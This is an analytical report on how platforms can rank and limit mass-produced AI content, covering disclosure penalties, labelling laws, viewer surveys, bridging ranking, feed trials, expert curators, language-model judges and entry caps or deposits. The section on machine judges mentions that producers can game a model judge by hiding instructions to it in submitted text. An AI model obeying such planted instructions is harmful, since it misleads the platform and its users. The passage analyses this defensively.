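| Penalty of 0.2 | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Penalty of 0.3 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Penalty of 0.2, and half the reach for known AI content | 62% | 38% | 0% |

Penalizing creators for hiding AI use makes more of them disclose it, but penalizing AI content itself makes fewer disclose. Creators who disclose are then always penalized, while those who hide their AI use are penalized only if caught, so everyone who still uses AI hides it. A platform that wants truthful labels therefore has to be careful how it treats labelled posts.

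Even the penalty for concealment does harm here, because it pushes some creators back to working by hand, which costs five times as much and produces nothing better. The paper finds that mandatory disclosure always lowers creators' total earnings after costs, and that it improves the average quality of content only if AI work is worse than human work. When AI becomes good enough, the most profitable penalty for the platform falls to zero, because catching concealed AI content only makes viewers value it less. A better detector then reduces the platform's profit, so the platform has little reason to build one.

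The model measures what a platform earns from engagement and assumes that engagement rises with quality, so it can't test whether engagement is a good proxy. It also assumes that falsely accused human creators can clear their names without spending time or money. If appeals take time or often fail, working by hand is less attractive than the table suggests.

### What listeners want

In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, about 80% agreed that platforms should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Among people who use streaming services, 72% wanted to know when their service recommended fully AI-generated music, but only 41% wanted to filter it out. A label would therefore satisfy many people who don't want to filter the music out. The survey also found that 61% would listen to such music at least once,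 out of curiosity.

Deezer uses its AI labels as a selling point, so it had an interest in this result, and respondents lose nothing by saying yes to more information. Its data on behaviour are more revealing. Of over 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none. These are different groups, but the gap suggests that many listeners have saved AI songs without knowing it. One could take this as proof that they need labels or that they liked the songs.

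### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes to visibly disclose it. Systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which has just ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover many social media users.

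A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe such labelling as a clear expectation rather than a direct obligation.

Since September 2025, China has required visible labels and hidden metadata marks on AI-generated content. Platforms there must check for the marks and warn users about content they suspect is AI-generated. California's AI Transparency Act has required large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures and offer a free detection tool since August 2, 2026. From January 2027, large platforms in California must also show users the provenance data that comes with a file, and must not knowingly strip it.

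These laws deal with deception more than quality. The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes wouldn't cover an obvious cartoon about a muscular cat, even if someone uploaded thousands of copies. None of these laws requires platforms to rank AI content lower.

### Is origin a fair stand-in for quality?

Knowing who made an item doesn't tell anyone whether it's good. People wrote Demand Media's three near-identical articles about credit cards, and some AI novels have sold tens of thousands of copies. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) reports an experiment with 817 American adults, who rated AI-generated portraits higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. A filter that removed AI-generated images would therefore have removed the higher-rated pictures. Telling participants that AI had made a picture lowered its rating.

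The case for filtering is that origin can still be a useful clue to quality when there are too many items to test. Suppose a platform receives 600 AI items, of which 5% are good, and 400 human items, of which 15% are good.

| Filter | Items left | Good items left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Removes all AI items | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Removes 58% of AI items | 652 | 73 | 11% |

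The perfect filter removes a third of the good items and keeps 340 poor human ones. But it also lets the platform show each remaining item to two and a half times as many test viewers, which makes the 60 good ones easier to find. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the gap in quality between AI and human work. If 15% of the AI items were good too, the filter would remove 90 of 150 good items without raising the share of good items among those left. The gap can also shrink over time, as the gap in popularity did for books on Amazon.

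LinkedIn says it wants to avoid this problem by acting against low-value posts rather than the use of AI, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* (2026). This is fairer in principle, but it requires LinkedIn to judge quality directly, the hard task that ranking by origin was supposed to avoid.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has suggested identifying real media instead of trying to detect AI content. This makes good sense for news photographs, because viewers want to know whether a camera was there. A digitally signed photograph becomes more useful as convincing fakes become more common. But a signature can't show that a person composed a novel or an essay, since someone can type out a chatbot's words by hand. If platforms treated every unsigned photo as suspect, they would also penalise people with older phones.

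Origin sometimes affects an item's value. A post about losing a job and finding another is worth much less if it never happened, while a table of tax rates is just as useful whoever compiled it, provided the numbers are right. This is an argument for letting users choose whether to filter by origin, since the 41% who want to filter out AI music could do so without removing it for everyone else. But the filter would depend on honest labels, and the more people used it, the more listeners a creator would lose by disclosing that a song was made with AI.

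## Other signals: surveys, trusted curators, machine judges and entry limits

Ranking by origin only works if a platform knows who made an item, and often it doesn't. It can instead get better evidence about the item itself from viewers, experts or a machine. It can also reduce the number of items that need judging.

### Asking viewers

A platform can ask a small random sample of viewers a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what companies had learned from such surveys, based on public evidence and a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys.

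Few people answer surveys. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is at most one answer per 10,000 views, so a new video with 100 test viewers will almost never get one. An academic news service had similar trouble with its weekly surveys, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025).

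Platforms therefore train a model on the survey answers they get and use it to predict how everyone else would answer. They include this prediction in the ranking score alongside predicted likes and replies. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with real answers.

In 2024, the reviewers knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys made people more likely to come back. Companies have since published some. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules had identified as good matches were good matches. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking produced 5.4% more high ratings, 6.84% fewer low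 ones and 5.2% more engagement. Meta says retention also improved. Kuaishou's gains were smaller, with satisfied answers up by less than 1%.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) compared three survey questions on a large video feed. Asking people how likely they were to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time did not significantly improve the predictions. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits could therefore drop the one closest to quality.

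Surveys also have trouble detecting content that pleases people but misinforms them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 500 people reacted to short posts on political and social topics, and about 1,000 others then saw feeds made from those posts. People often found the most engaging posts insightful and high in quality, so the posts would have scored well in a satisfaction survey, but they tended to leave people with less accurate and more polarised beliefs.

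Random sampling limits the influence of bots on surveys, as it does with test audiences, but bots can still skew the results because few real people answer. If 2% of accounts are bots that always answer, and 2% of real people answer, about half of the answers come from bots. Producers can also target the model that predicts survey answers. Meta's model uses the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, so content that raises those may also raise its predicted satisfaction. Surveys can also come too early to measure whether content was useful. Kuaishou can ask its question after seven seconds of viewing, before viewers have had time to try a video's cure for back pain.

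### Short-term engagement and retention

Even a company that cares only about income has a reason to use signals other than engagement, because content that people click on now may drive them away later. Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments that lasted long enough to show this.

Facebook turned off some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait and ad farms, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

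Companies usually test a ranking change for one or two weeks, which would have given the wrong answer in both cases. The Kuaishou test lasted seven days and the test by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted fourteen, so neither was long enough to establish the long-term effects of survey-based ranking.

Suppose users watch one feed for 60 minutes a day, but 1% of them leave each month. Users watch a better feed for 57 minutes a day, and 0.5% leave each month. If both feeds start with the same number of users, the better feed has less total daily viewing for about ten months, and more after that.

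Removing ranking isn't an easy solution. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, and the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook rose by 70%. But the normal feeds included quality measures, so these results don't support ranking by engagement alone.

Retention is harder to game than clicks because a single video rarely determines whether someone comes back next month. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of any single video's quality. People may also come back out of habit.

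### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking rewards items that appeal to people who usually disagree, so a post that attacks one group will probably rank low even if it gets plenty of likes from another. In the simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, an item's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least.

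Suppose 70 people in group A and 30 in group B rate three items.

| Item | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group B | 90% | 5% | 64.5% | 5% |
| Guide to the new bus timetable | 60% | 55% | 58.5% | 55% |
| AI video of a kitten | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The attack ranks above the guide on overall approval and below it on the bridging score, but the kitten ranks first on both. Bridging penalises content that succeeds by dividing people, so it doesn't lower the rank of slop that everyone finds mildly pleasant.

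*Community by Design* (2025) compares several formulas used in real systems. Polis, a tool that lets people vote on each other's statements, multiplies the groups' approval rates, giving 4.5% for the attack and 33% for the guide. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, estimates the political position of each rater and each note. It then scores a note by the support these positions don't explain.

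*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether bridging rewards vague statements that each side can read in its own way. In four sets of Polis votes, it found that more ambiguous statements did not get more support across groups, and sometimes got less. There is some evidence that bridging tracks quality. An internal Facebook study from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

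A producer can game a bridging score by adding fake members to the opposing group. In the example, 35 fake members who approve of the attack would raise its approval in group B from 5% to 56%, just above the guide's. The fake members would first have to vote like group B for a while, but AI agents could do that cheaply. Gitcoin, a system for funding open-source software, partly defends against this by using square roots to give larger groups less than proportional weight, because members of a group tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 accounts that always vote together count as only 10, the producer needs many more of them.

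### Trials of re-ranked feeds

Researchers can test such rankings without a platform's help, with a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They varied how many posts users saw that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Showing fewer of these posts reduced polarisation by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the parties.

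A larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), studied 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Some kept their normal feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one by 1.5 points. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce time spent on a platform. However, users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with two versions that added posts from accounts they didn't follow.

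The version closest to the table above used a language model to identify political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, interesting and engaging. On its own, it had no statistically significant effect on polarisation, and it reduced time on X. Two other versions did reduce polarisation significantly, one by adding news from 95 credible sources and the other by promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones. The added news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

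Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the same election, 2,000 users got an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. The engagement-based feed had about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, users of the feed with demotions enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based one.

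Demoting very frequent posters is the part of this design most relevant to mass-produced AI content. It makes posting a hundred times a day from one account less worthwhile, though a producer could get around it by spreading the posts across many accounts.

These trials measured outcomes such as hostility, toxicity and enjoyment, and experts didn't judge the posts in any of them. The trials also changed the feeds of only a few users, so creators had no reason to adapt. If a whole platform switched to bridging, some creators might write more constructively, while others would use AI to write whatever the classifier scored as constructive.

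### The BoLe proposal

Zou and Xu want different judges for different kinds of content. Some content only has to meet a need, like a cheap breakfast that is clean and filling. Machines and entry rules can check whether it is good enough. Other work expresses something, and people value it for its own sake, so a better piece is always worth more. They want trusted people to choose this work and algorithms to spread those choices. They call this the BoLe system, after a man in ancient China who was famous for judging horses.

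Zou and Xu reason that a pass or fail takes one bit of information, while sorting work into K levels takes log₂K bits, or three bits for eight levels. They think a careful look from an expert may provide as much information as hundreds or thousands of ordinary viewers' swipes, but they don't test this. The two kinds of content are also hard to tell apart. Zou and Xu's example of content that meets a need is AI short dramas, which many people presumably watch for pleasure.

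The writing platform Medium introduced an early version, called Boost, in 2023. Invited editors nominate stories, Medium's staff make the final decision, and the algorithm shows the approved stories to more people. WeChat began a closed test of a similar scheme in October 2026. Zou and Xu report no results from either scheme, and one of them is a judge in the WeChat test and so has a stake in the idea. The best evidence for expert judges may be the study of Amazon books, in which critics' reviews helped buyers more than star ratings did, but only for the few books that critics covered.

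Coverage is a serious problem for the proposal. If an expert spends five minutes on each video, a platform with a million new videos a day needs over 10,000 full-time experts, or about 1,000 if machines first reject 90% of the videos. 100 test viewers who each watch a video for five seconds spend about eight minutes in total. The expert takes slightly less time, but the platform has to pay for it. Medium needs far fewer people because its editors nominate only stories they come across, but this means a newcomer's story can be nominated only if an editor sees it.

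Somebody also has to choose the judges. A platform can pick people whose taste suits its advertisers. If readers choose instead, by following the judges they like, the platform is again relying on follower counts, which bots can inflate. Zou and Xu point to economic research suggesting that a monopoly certifier tends to reveal only whether something passes, while competing certifiers give more detail. This is a good argument for several independent groups of judges.

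Zou and Xu expect readers to keep judges honest by losing trust in those who recommend bad work. In their model, a reader's trust starts from a Beta(α, β) distribution. After *m* recommendations, of which *h* were good, the reader expects the next one to be good with probability

(α + h) / (α + β + m)

With α = β = 1, a judge with 80 good recommendations out of 100 has a trust level of 79.4%. If the judge then takes a bribe to recommend something bad, trust falls only to 78.6%. An established judge can therefore take a few bribes and lose little trust, unless readers find out. The model also doesn't penalise favouritism between equally good works. A judge who recommends only good work by friends keeps a perfect record, and readers never learn about equally good work by strangers.

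People could use cheap AI to flood the judges with submissions and personal pitches, or to study the judges' past choices and imitate them. If careful readers still think the result is excellent, it's debatable whether the imitation counts as gaming.

### Language models as judges

A language model could examine all one million videos. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants expected generative AI to make measuring quality cheaper and faster, but were unsure how much human involvement to keep.

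A platform can use a language model in ranking without using it to judge quality. The guide to X's code describes the ranking model as based on Grok, xAI's language model, but the model predicts likes, replies and other reactions, so it isn't an independent check on engagement. X's automatic "llm slop" label is closer to a judgement of the content itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could tell which of four real answers to a question had received the most engagement. The four models they tried picked the right one only 8% to 16% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.18 with the actual engagement rankings. The models were bad at predicting votes, but they could still be useful judges of quality if they were right where the crowd was wrong. The study had no expert ratings to test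 that.

The paper also cites earlier research showing that model judges can favour longer answers and their own text. Even a small bias would matter at the top of a ranking. Suppose half of all items are AI-made, human and AI items are equally good on average, and scores in each group follow a bell curve. If the judge scores AI items 0.3 standard deviations too high, AI items will fill about 69% of the top 1%. But people in the same study preferred the AI answers in most blind comparisons, so a model that prefers AI text isn't necessarily biased.

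Machine judges are probably the easiest of these signals to game. As with predicted engagement, a producer can generate many drafts and submit the one that a similar model scores highest. Producers can also hide instructions to the judge in the text. A platform can make both tactics harder by keeping its model secret and changing it often.

### Limits on entry

A platform can also limit how much people submit. Two early examples were emergency measures. Zou and Xu recount how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld blocked more than 500 AI-generated spam submissions in the first 20 days of February 2023, then closed to all writers because its editors couldn't keep up. It reopened the following month. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, partly because its moderators were overwhelmed. It called the ban temporary but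 later made it a standing rule. Hutchinson thinks some social platform will inevitably ban all AI content. Such a ban would depend on AI detection, which makes errors.

Since September 2023, Amazon has limited each account on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. That still allows 1,095 books a year, far more than the 200-plus that one romance writer reportedly released in a year. At three books a day, about 3,300 accounts could produce all of the roughly 300,000 e-books that come out on Amazon each month. The cap stops the most extreme uploaders without restricting first-time novelists, but it can't do much to reduce the total number of new books.

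A refundable deposit would put a price on each item again. Suppose the item in the earlier example, which costs 10 cents to make and earns 50 cents on average, is an AI video. The platform takes a $1 deposit and keeps it if reviewers decide the video is spam. If they catch 90% of spam, the producer loses an average of 90 cents in deposits per video, which is more than the 40-cent profit. Mass production stays profitable if they catch only 30%, and breaks even at 40%. A deposit therefore makes a moderately good judge more effective but can't replace one.

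If reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of an honest creator's videos, the creator would lose an average of 5 cents per video. That's a small amount for a studio, but a student in a poor country might not be able to leave a dollar tied up in every video.

Proof of personhood gives each human one credential, for example after checking an identity document or scanning an iris. Amazon could then apply its cap to people rather than accounts, and bots would find it harder to answer surveys or pose as group B. But the credential wouldn't show that its owner made the item, and people could rent theirs out. Michael Smith, the streaming fraudster, was already paying people to open accounts. Requiring a credential would also exclude people without documents and put off those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

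Zou and Xu point out that platforms need looser entry limits to find new talent and tighter ones to keep out mass-produced work. These aims didn't conflict when most newcomers were serious. How much a limit now hurts newcomers depends a lot on its type. A generous daily cap hardly affects them, because few beginners have three books to publish in a day. Closing submissions or admitting people by invitation hurts them most, since established writers often already know an editor.
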